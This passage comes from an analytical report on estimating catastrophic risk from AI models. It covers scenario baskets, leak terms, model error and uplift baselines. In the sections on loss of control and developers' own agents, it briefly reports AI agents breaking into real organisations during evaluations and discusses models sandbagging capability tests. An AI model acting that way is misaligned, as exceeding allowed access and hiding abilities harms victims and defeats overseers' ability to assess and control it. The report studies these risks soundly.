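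Righetti chose to model epidemics caused by lone attackers because epidemics can kill far more people than most other biological attacks, and because lone attackers are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. He also wanted to study one scenario in depth. Even within this scenario, the result depends on which kinds of AI help the analyst includes. His median of 14,000 expected deaths a year assumes that AI helps with laboratory work and attack planning. If AI also helped to identify dangerous viruses, the median would rise to 50,000.

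Righetti suggests that his estimate might be better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems with these capabilities. A lower bound can show that a model exceeds a risk limit, but not that it complies with one. If the limit for all biological risk were 1% a year, and his median of 1.05% were accurate, the model would exceed it. If the limit were 2%, the estimate wouldn't show whether the model complied, because the risk from states, larger groups and other weapons could easily make up the difference.

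### GovAI's model of data-destroying worms

While SaferAI preferred common attacks, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, chose a rare and very damaging one. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Their model covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. Since 2009, only two such worms have caused at least $1 billion in damage, both in 2017: WannaCry (about $1 billion) and NotPetya (about $10 billion). None of SaferAI's nine scenarios is a worm of this kind, so the two ways of choosing scenarios give quite different pictures of AI's cyber risk.

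The case for studying worms is that many people would release one if they could, but a single difficult task stops most of them. That task is developing what the GovAI team calls an "elite exploit", which is code that breaks into software on more than 10 million systems, gives the attacker a high level of control and works without the victim clicking on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both attacks came within about two months after a leak made those exploits public.

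Halstead and Righetti asked how much the economic risk from these worms would rise if AI removed this obstacle. In their hypothetical scenario, a test shows that access to AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By the survey's uncertain count, there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. The scenario assumes that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards.

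The GovAI team estimated the risk with a model and also asked people to estimate it directly. For each of five classes of attacker, the model multiplies the probability that the class is capable of an attack by the probability that at least one member is willing. It then combines these results into the probability of at least one attack and multiplies that by the damage. It counts only the year's first major attack, because that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators, effects that would be hard to model.

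Eight cybersecurity experts and thirteen top forecasters answered the pilot survey in the summer of 2025. Only four experts and thirteen forecasters answered a second wave that winter. The team chose experts it could easily reach, so they weren't a representative sample. Respondents read a shortened draft of the study without its probability estimates, so the estimates couldn't anchor their answers as Righetti's figures could anchor his reviewers.

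With the assumed AI capability, the survey's median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose about threefold. Median expected damage from all such worms in the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A rise to $20 billion, for example, would be an increase of $10 billion if damage had doubled and $16 billion if it had risen fivefold. The risk model gave a smaller increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year, probably in part because it stops after the first attack, while the survey question counted all attacks.

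Asking experts directly for their estimate of the total risk is also a useful check on the choice of scenarios. If their estimates are consistently higher than the model's, they may be thinking of routes to harm that the model leaves out. But they can't take account of routes that nobody has thought of, and their total doesn't show where the risk comes from.

These answers predate Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better at writing exploits than earlier systems. The median expert had expected AI to reach the assumed capability in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They did not investigate Mythos in depth, but they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would qualify.

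### Scaling a basket up to a domain

An analyst needs an estimate of total cyber risk from AI to apply a limit to it. The analyst can add up the risk from the modelled scenarios, which counts the risk from all other scenarios as zero. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the modelled scenarios as representative, like the basket of goods in a price index, and scale up their total.

Murray and colleagues propose a basket of scenarios but adjust the limit instead of the estimate. An analyst would work out how each modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents, then use that to convert the general limit into a limit for the scenario. Dividing the limit by four, for example, gives the same verdict as multiplying the estimate by four, and the analyst has to choose the factor in both cases.

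Suppose that without AI, cyberattacks cause $4 billion of damage a year in a country. Three modelled scenarios account for half of the recorded attacks but only a quarter of the damage, or $1 billion. A new AI system raises the damage in these three scenarios by 20%, or $200 million. The limit on added damage is $500 million.

| How the analyst reaches a total | Added damage a year | Verdict at $500 million |
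|---|---|---|
| Add up the three scenarios | $200 million | Pass |
| Scale up by their share of attacks (half) | $400 million | Pass |
| Scale up by their share of damage (a quarter) | $800 million | Fail |
| Assume that damage from all other attacks rises by 5% | $350 million | Pass |

Scaling by damage suits a limit in dollars better than scaling by the number of attacks, but it assumes that AI raises the damage from all other attacks by the same 20%. If the analyst picked the three scenarios because AI was likely to help with them, as SaferAI's filter does, the true increase elsewhere may well be smaller. It could also be larger, because attacks that were too difficult before AI don't appear in past losses. If AI made such an attack possible and it caused $400 million of damage a year, the total in the last row would rise to $750 million and exceed the limit.

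Scaling also exaggerates what safeguards achieve. If the developer blocks 90% of the added damage in the three modelled scenarios, the estimate falls from $800 million to $80 million. This assumes the safeguards work equally well against unmodelled attacks, but a developer that knows which scenarios are in the basket can aim its safeguards at them. A separate allowance for scenarios outside the basket would not shrink when the developer blocks damage in the modelled ones.

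To make the factor harder to manipulate, a regulator could require developers to commit to its value before they calculate the estimate. A reviewer could then pick a few unmodelled scenarios at random, commission rough estimates of them and compare the results with what the factor implies.

### Which domains get numbers

According to Murray and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice treats four kinds of risk as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. SaferAI's nine models and GovAI's worm model cover parts of cyber offence, and Righetti's model covers part of biological risk. All of these models concern people who misuse AI.

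SaferAI thinks its method could cover all four, because each involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. This argument seems weakest for manipulation. A ransom payment can be measured in dollars, but there is no obvious unit for the harm done when an AI system changes a million people's political opinions.

Loss of control is difficult to model for other reasons. Murray and colleagues point out that it has no baseline in the usual sense, since without the AI system there is nothing to lose control of. Analysts also have no past loss-of-control catastrophes to count, so a filter for historically common scenarios would exclude it. Sabotage by an AI system, which would probably count as loss of control, can look like an ordinary cyberattack but have a different cause. OpenAI's agents were not working for a criminal gang or a hostile state when they broke into Hugging Face in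 July 2026, but each of SaferAI's nine scenarios begins with a human attacker or a state.

Leaving out the ways an AI system might itself misbehave can also distort estimates of misuse risk, which often rely on capability tests. If a model deliberately performed badly on the tests (sandbagging), or if the testers failed to bring out its full abilities, the estimates for many scenarios would be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such failures, if analysts modelled it explicitly, would influence the result more than any other parameter.

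Other researchers cover more ground with less precision. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Wisakanto and colleagues that starts from a model's knowledge and capabilities and sorts risks into broad bands of severity and likelihood. Starting from the model makes it easier to find unprecedented routes to harm, but Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. They also describe 2025 work by Chin that maps routes to catastrophe, including loss of control, without putting numbers on them.

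A company could therefore report a "catastrophic risk" of 0.3% a year that covered only biological and cyber misuse. Caputo and colleagues suggest that the severity of loss of control may be too uncertain to estimate. If loss of control can't be estimated, the company could describe that risk in words. Leaving it out of the total without saying so would treat it as zero, which is a very confident estimate. A reviewer should ask which domains a figure includes and how the developer decided about the others.

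### Arguments for and against a narrow scope

The main argument for narrow scenarios is that other people can find mistakes in them. SaferAI tested this by replacing three of the twelve probabilities in one of its baseline models, and the reasons given for them, with false ones before sending the model to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, in a field with fairly good data, but he could hardly have found such errors in a single overall figure for cyber risk.

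Narrow scenarios can also produce predictions that can be checked against later events. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can reliably solve every task in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for companies that track cyberattacks to notice.

The argument against focusing on a few scenarios is that a decision to release a model depends on its total risk, which better estimates of those scenarios may do little to narrow. Suppose that a well-studied scenario has a risk of 0.05% to 0.2% a year, and all the unstudied ones together have a risk of 0.01% to 1%. The total is then roughly 0.06% to 1.2%. If further research established that the well-studied scenario's risk was exactly 0.1%, the total would still range from about 0.11% to 1.1%. Even a crude estimate that lowered the upper end for the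 unstudied scenarios from 1% to 0.3% would help far more, because the total would then be at most about 0.5%.

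## Allowing for pathways the model leaves out

In a Bayesian network, an estimate for the routes that nobody has studied, even a crude one, can be included as a leak term, which is the probability that an event happens although none of its modelled causes has happened. Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network with a deceptive email, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Adding a leak of 5% for all other ways in combined, such as a bribed employee or a stolen laptop, raises this to about 47%.

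The leak makes little difference here because the modelled routes often succeed, but it matters much more when they rarely do. In SaferAI's cyber models, an attack fails if any step fails. An attack with ten steps that each succeed half the time has a 0.1% chance of success. If attackers who are stopped on this route find some other way 1% of the time, the chance rises to 1.1%, which is eleven times as high.

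Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term is important and don't claim to have included every path to success. But for simplicity they set the term to zero, both where an attacker has alternatives and where every step is required. This keeps the model easy to follow, since every part of the result comes from a step that a critic can dispute. However, the output is then only the probability of harm by the listed routes, and anyone who compares it with a limit is likely to read it as the total probability of the harm.

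Setting the leak to zero can also distort estimates of uplift. Suppose that AI raises the modelled risk from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, and that the unmodelled routes add another 0.3% a year with or without AI. The model correctly estimates the added risk at 0.1 percentage points, but it wrongly implies that AI doubles the risk, since the total rises only from 0.4% to 0.5%. If AI also doubles the risk from the unmodelled routes, the true added risk is 0.4 percentage points, four times the model's estimate.

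Experts may include part of the leak in their answers without saying so. An expert who estimates how likely a state's hackers are to get into a network can draw on everything they know about how hackers get in. Murray and colleagues point out that splitting this question into specific pathways will inevitably miss some possibilities that the overall judgement might have covered. Setting the leak to zero therefore leaves out more of the risk in a finely divided model.

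### Intrusions by developers' own agents

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an attack that falls outside all nine of SaferAI's scenarios. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of July, in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

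SaferAI expected new kinds of attack to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the twelve months in which the intrusions happened. The intrusions are consistent with that expectation, which was about the share of the damage, because human criminals almost certainly caused far more damage in the same months. But they show that the probability of an AI system breaking into a real organisation without a human attacker is above zero.

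A developer could use these intrusions to estimate a leak. Intrusions into four organisations in about four months are equivalent to a rate of about twelve a year. If one such intrusion in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, the leak would be 0.12% a year. There is some evidence for the rate, though it covers only disclosed cases and developers may since have made their tests safer. There is no evidence for the figure of one in 10,000, and changing it by a factor of ten either way would give a leak from 0.012% to 1.2% a year.

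### Four treatments of the remainder

An analyst can set the risk from pathways the model leaves out to zero, add a fixed allowance for it, multiply the modelled risk by a factor, or state that the estimate is only a lower bound. In the table, the modelled risk is 0.04% a year, and safeguards then remove 90% of it.

| Treatment | Estimate without safeguards | Estimate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
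| Leak of zero | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| Fixed allowance of 0.08 points | 0.12% | 0.084% |
| Factor of three | 0.12% | 0.012% |
| Lower bound | At least 0.04% | At least 0.004% |

Without safeguards, the allowance and the factor give the same result, and the model fails a 0.1% limit under both. With safeguards, it passes under both, but the estimates differ sevenfold. The factor, like scaling up a basket of scenarios, assumes that the safeguards would also block the missing routes. A fixed allowance is more sensible for routes with a different cause, such as the intrusions of 2026, because a filter that refuses to help criminals may do nothing to stop an agent under test.

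A developer can lower its estimate under any of these treatments by leaving out a scenario. The factor makes this worse, because leaving out 0.01 points of modelled risk then lowers the total by 0.03 points. A regulator could discourage such omissions by setting a high initial allowance and reducing it only when the developer models another group of pathways.

Presenting the estimate as a lower bound is the most candid treatment but, as with Righetti's estimate, it doesn't prove compliance. Developers' policies have tended to rely on qualitative arguments instead. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five developers' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none had a process for estimating the risk from unknown pathways. Anthropic's March 2025 policy called for a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed substantial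 risk, but made no commitments about highly persuasive AI because the company said it didn't yet understand it well enough. Collman and his co-authors object that poor understanding of a risk is no evidence that it is small. They write for MIRI, a research institute, and believe that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but their objection doesn't depend on that belief.

### Experiments with missing branches

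Psychological experiments suggest that if experts were shown the modelled routes and asked how much risk lies elsewhere, in order to set the leak, their answers would be too low. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how people judge a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree for a car that wouldn't start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and mischief, plus one for all other problems.

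Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version from which the researchers had removed three branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the whole share of the removed branches to "other". The results come from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*:

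| Participants | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", shortened tree | "Other" if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because with the same branches removed, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16%. But the two groups of mechanics had just 13 and 16 people, and even the mechanics put "other" at half of what it should have been.

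In a second study, the researchers found the same effect. They also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely, and this effect matters more for risk estimates.

Later researchers found the effect again. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, took it as established and tested three explanations: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure which causes belong in which branch, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't fully adjust for missing causes.

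If the effect carries over to AI risk, experts who estimate the leak (the risk from pathways the model leaves out) with the scenario list in front of them could put it at a half or a third of its true value. The error may well be larger, since mechanics have seen many cars that wouldn't start, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Analysts could ask experts to estimate the total risk before showing them the model.

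They could also have two teams list routes separately and compare the lists. Suppose one team finds 20 routes, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all routes, there are 30 in total, five more than the 25 the teams listed between them. The number missing is probably higher than five, because people with similar training tend to think of the same things. The comparison doesn't measure how likely each route is, but it would at least give a reviewer a reason to reject a leak of zero.

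### The chance that the model is wrong

A model can also be wrong about the routes it does include. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is really the risk on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | model sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | model unsound) × P(unsound)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that a developer's model puts the risk at 0.001% a year, that there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, and that the risk in that case is 1%. Then

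P(harm) = 0.001% × 0.99 + 1% × 0.01 ≈ 0.011%

The result is eleven times the modelled risk, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Better safeguards that cut the modelled risk to 0.0001% would barely change the total, which would still be just over 0.01%. To get below that, the developer would have to make the model more trustworthy or show that the danger would be small even if the model were wrong.

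The correction matters mainly for claims of very low risk. With the same assumptions about error, a modelled risk of 1% stays at 1%. An extreme example concerns the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far more likely than that.

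Ord and colleagues divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Their example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Errors of calculation can have simpler causes, such as the mislabelled parameter in Righetti's summary.

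To gauge how often careful arguments are wrong, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. A 1% chance of a serious flaw seems too low for a new kind of risk model with dozens of contested inputs.

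### The objection that the error term is a guess

A serious objection to the formula is that nobody knows the risk if the model is unsound, so the formula replaces a calculation with a guess. If the chance of an unsound model could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and the risk in that case anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, their product ranges from 0.00001% to 1%, so an analyst could reach almost any conclusion by choosing values within those ranges.

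But leaving the term out sets it to zero, which is also a guess, and a less plausible one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Collman and colleagues likewise want developers to quantify their uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and to update it as they learn more.

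Ord and colleagues suggest using the formula to work out how small the error term would have to be, which avoids settling on a guess. Suppose the limit is 0.01% a year and the modelled risk is 0.001%. The error term can then be at most about 0.009%. If the model has a 1% chance of being unsound, the developer has to argue that the risk in that case is below 0.9%. This would be hard to support for biological misuse, since the median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI could match top virologists. That figure includes attacks that would happen without AI, so the developer might still be able to support the claim.

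Error can make an estimate of a moderate risk too high as easily as too low. But when the modelled risk is 0.001%, the true risk can be at most 0.001 percentage points lower, while it could be far higher. Even so, correcting an error can lower a very small estimate, and a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real. Physicists had put the risk that an American collider would create a destructive form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found a serious flaw in the argument, and their corrected bound was lower, at less than one in a trillion.

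Others worry that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that a pencil has no plausible mechanism for doing so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. The formula also applies to their own paper. Suppose a reported risk is one in a billion, and their method would raise it to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported figure should stand, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

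The most useful response to model error is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two models each have a 1% chance of being unsound and their errors are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.01%. In the example above, the error term would fall from 0.01% to 0.0001%. But if the second model fails in 30% of the cases where the first does, perhaps because both rely on the same experts or benchmark, the term falls only to 0.003%. SaferAI's nine models share two benchmarks, and eight of them use the same simulated experts, so their agreement would be weak evidence that any one of them is sound.

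### Reactor accidents, predicted and counted

Nuclear power offers a rare chance to compare an early risk model with later events. The American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees and related diagrams to estimate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. According to Slovic and colleagues, the Lewis Committee, which reviewed the study, concluded in 1978 that its error bands were too narrow but couldn't say by how much. The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania followed in 1979.

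The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, we would expect about one core to have melted in that time. The actual number depends on the rules for counting.

| What counts | Number | Rate compared with the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | About 3 times |
| Reactors damaged in those accidents | 5 | About 5 times |
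| Accidents, without Chernobyl | 2 | About 2 times |
| Reactors, with partial melting at Fermi 1, Lucens and Saint-Laurent (twice) | 9 | About 9 times |
| American light-water reactors only, in about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 | About 4 times |

Each rule is defensible. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the American study did not cover. The three meltdowns at Fukushima count separately in an estimate of how often a reactor melts, but only once in an estimate of how often an accident happens, because they had one cause. Lucens was a small experimental plant, and at Saint-Laurent only a little of the fuel melted.

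Chance could also explain some of the difference. If the true rate were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more in that time. A single American accident is even weaker evidence, since at the predicted rate there would have been a 22% chance of at least one. The record suggests, but doesn't prove, that the study's estimate was several times too low.

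The accidents also show where such models tend to go wrong. Three Mile Island began with a small loss of coolant, a type of accident that the study had considered important, but the operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem and made it worse. In 1975, a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Safety systems that should have backed each other up also failed together at Fukushima.

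An error of two to nine times would be good for an AI risk estimate, because the reactor analysts had data on pumps and valves and were studying a technology that changed slowly. Tripling an AI estimate, as in the earlier table, would therefore be a modest correction.

### Rare attacks with enormous damage

A model can include the right pathway but leave out its worst outcomes. This matters most for fat-tailed harms, where a few extreme events account for much of the total damage. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately. Their experts give a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values for each quantity, but these values describe uncertainty about the average, not how much damage varies between attacks.

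For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues fit a PERT distribution, a curve with a fixed minimum and maximum whose mean is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

If the average damage per successful attack is most likely $5 million, and lies between $1 million and $50 million, the mean is about $11.8 million. If one success in 1,000 spreads out of control and costs $10 billion, as NotPetya did, that adds $10 million to the average. An expert who was thinking of typical attacks would have missed this possibility, so the expected damage would be almost twice the estimate.

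The error is far greater for a limit on catastrophes. With 100 successful attacks a year, the chance of at least one $10 billion disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. But the model would put the probability of a $10 billion year at zero, because its losses can't exceed 100 × $50 million, or $5 billion, in any year.

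## Choosing the baseline for uplift

The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. The same model can appear to multiply a risk by seven when compared with a world without AI, yet leave it almost unchanged when compared with a world in which competitors already sell something similar.

### Five baselines for the same model

Suppose a new model brings the annual risk in Righetti's epidemic scenario to 1.05%, regardless of which weaker models are available. The 0.15% in the table is his estimate of the risk without AI help, and the other four baseline risks are made up for illustration.

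| Baseline | Question it answers | Risk without the new model | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | How much has AI as a whole changed the danger? | 0.15% | 0.90 points |
| Today's internet, without chatbots | How much does the model help someone who could otherwise only search the web? | 0.20% | 0.85 points |
| Best open-weight model | How much does it add to what anyone can already download? | 0.60% | 0.45 points |
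| Developer's previous model | What does this upgrade change? | 0.85% | 0.20 points |
| Rivals' current models | What would change if this developer alone held its model back? | 1.00% | 0.05 points |

If the limit were 0.5 points of added risk, the model would fail against the first two baselines and pass against the other three.

The no-AI baseline is the hardest to manipulate because new releases cannot raise it. However, researchers can no longer observe it, and it assumes that defenders as well as attackers lack AI. Researchers can create the internet baseline in an experiment by blocking chatbots for half of the participants, but this baseline rises as ordinary websites improve and AI-written instructions appear on them.

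The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to use, since the developer can run the same tests on the old and new models. However, any error in the earlier risk estimate carries over. If the developer underestimated an earlier model's risk and accepted the model on that basis, every later comparison includes that model's true risk in the baseline.

The open-weight baseline is the easiest to defend of those that change over time, because a developer can't recall published weights and users can remove the safeguards. The analyst still has to show that attackers could run the open model and get equally good help from it. Rivals' commercial models make a weaker baseline, since a rival can later withdraw its model or strengthen its safeguards.

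### Limits on total risk and on added risk

A limit on total risk needs no baseline, so the model in the table would get the same verdict whichever row the developer preferred.

Total risk includes danger that the developer didn't cause. In Righetti's scenario, the risk would exceed a limit of 0.1% even if no AI existed. Such a limit would block a harmless model, and even one that lowered the risk from 0.15% to 0.12% by helping defenders.

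A limit on added risk avoids this problem, but it does not cap the existing risk. If the baseline were 5% a year, a model that raised the risk to 5.4% would pass a limit of 0.5 percentage points. An added-risk limit therefore suits a rule about what one developer may do, but a limit on total risk is better for judging how much danger the public faces. A company that reports only added risk or only total risk does not address both questions.

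Companies can also report uplift as a ratio, which is even more sensitive to the baseline. The model in the table multiplies the risk by 7 compared with no AI and by 1.05 compared with its rivals.

### Ten releases at 20% each

Comparing each release only with the last one, as in the earlier example of monthly updates, hides even more if the risk grows by a percentage each time. Suppose that the risk starts at 0.15% a year and that each of ten successive models adds 20% to the risk left by the one before. The total increase is

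1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

so the risk ends at about 0.93%. The first release adds 0.03 percentage points and the tenth adds about 0.15. With a limit of 0.2 points, all ten pass if the developer compares each with its predecessor. Against the original 0.15%, the fifth release already fails, because the risk has by then risen by 0.22 points. If the limit were a ratio, such as an increase of at most 25% per release, it would never stop anything. Twenty releases would multiply the risk by 38.

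The earlier models could come from different companies. Two developers could reach the same sixfold increase by taking turns releasing models, each comparing its new model with the other's latest. Both could truthfully say each time that their own release had made little difference.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes this as a "shifting goalpost" and notes that a fixed baseline year, such as 2023, can prevent it. The forum adds that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long term, and it regards the right baseline as an open question. One reason for its caution is that once AI in general is far more capable than it was in 2023, every capable new model exceeds the threshold, and the comparison no longer distinguishes a release that leaves the risk unchanged from one that doubles it.

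Developers could report both the change at each step and the change from a fixed baseline. Reviewers could then check the figures for consistency, because the ratios for the successive steps should multiply to the ratio to the fixed baseline. If a developer reports ten steps of 1.2, which multiply to about 6.2, but claims that risk has only doubled since the starting year, at least one figure is wrong.

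### The baselines in developers' policies

Developers use different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 list of six companies' biological thresholds, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources available in 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research or tools. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which METR quotes, refers to a baseline without generative AI.

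None of the six companies gave a number for how much uplift was too much. They used words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and the forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean. Righetti's threshold of ten more science graduates in every hundred is much easier to check.

Amazon's wording relaxes the requirement automatically when another developer releases a strong open model, because that model becomes one of the public tools. Meta's can have a similar effect because its critical threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which is hard to argue if a rival's model would serve equally well.

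OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 explicitly allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

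Anthropic has gone further and rewritten its policy to account for the behaviour of competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

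The newer policy sets conditions for what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems look less risky given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must explain what it knows about competitors' capabilities and protections, and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and one other officer decide.

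Two further provisions limit the effect. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk competitors have already caused. And if clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon match a highly capable Anthropic model, Anthropic will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

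The same policy also uses a fixed baseline. One threshold covers models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and a footnote sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model could therefore cross this threshold relative to 2023 while Anthropic justified its release by comparing it with rivals in 2026.

### Does withholding a model change anything?

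The argument for these provisions is that attackers would switch to a rival's model. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the change with reservations. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. It also notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

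The exception also weakens the incentive that such policies were meant to create. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023, describes the original aim as a "forcing function", meaning a company that had declared a model unsafe without certain protections would hurry to build them. With an exception for rivals' releases, a company that is late with its protections can still go ahead if its competitors are late too.

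A new model can add risk even when a comparable one is already available. Suppose the first company's safeguards fail against 10% of determined attackers. If a second company releases an equally capable model whose safeguards also fail against 10%, and the failures are independent, the share of attackers who can get help from at least one model rises from 10% to 19%. If the first company had instead published its model's weights without safeguards, all the attackers would already have had help, and a second model with safeguards would add almost nothing.

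The defence is therefore convincing for capabilities that anyone can download, but much less so for those that competitors keep behind safeguards. Developers may not know which case they are in, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitor clauses apply. A developer could also be wrong about what is unavoidable, since rivals may be waiting to see whether anyone else holds back.

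### SaferAI's baseline without AI

SaferAI chose a baseline with negligible or no use of AI for its nine cyber models. Each model was checked by one expert in the relevant kind of attack. Murray and colleagues used data that were two to three years old to approximate a world without AI.

Old data are useful for a baseline because attackers used less AI then. But the study came out in December 2025, and ChatGPT in November 2022, so some attackers in the data may already have had help from chatbots. That would make the baseline too high and the estimated uplift too low.

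A larger problem is that cybercrime also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose that one kind of attack caused $100 million of damage three years ago, and that without AI the damage would have grown by 15% a year, to about $152 million today. If experts who know today's attacks put the damage with AI at $200 million, a comparison with the old figure gives an uplift of $100 million, but the true uplift is about $48 million. If better defences would instead have cut the damage without AI to $80 million, the true uplift is $120 million. An analyst who doesn't know how the damage would have changed without AI can't tell whether the old baseline overstates or understates the uplift.

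Victims also conceal many attacks. If they conceal the same share with and without AI, the ratio between the two cases is unaffected, but the estimate of added damage in dollars is too low.

Better records of AI-assisted attacks would help, but Murray and colleagues point out that there are few data on harm that can be linked directly to AI. They consider biological weapons a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, since thirty years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rule out only an average risk above roughly 10% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. Both of Righetti's figures are far below that.

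### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems because both groups are tested in the same year. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti, 2026) describes the largest such trial of laboratory biology so far. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

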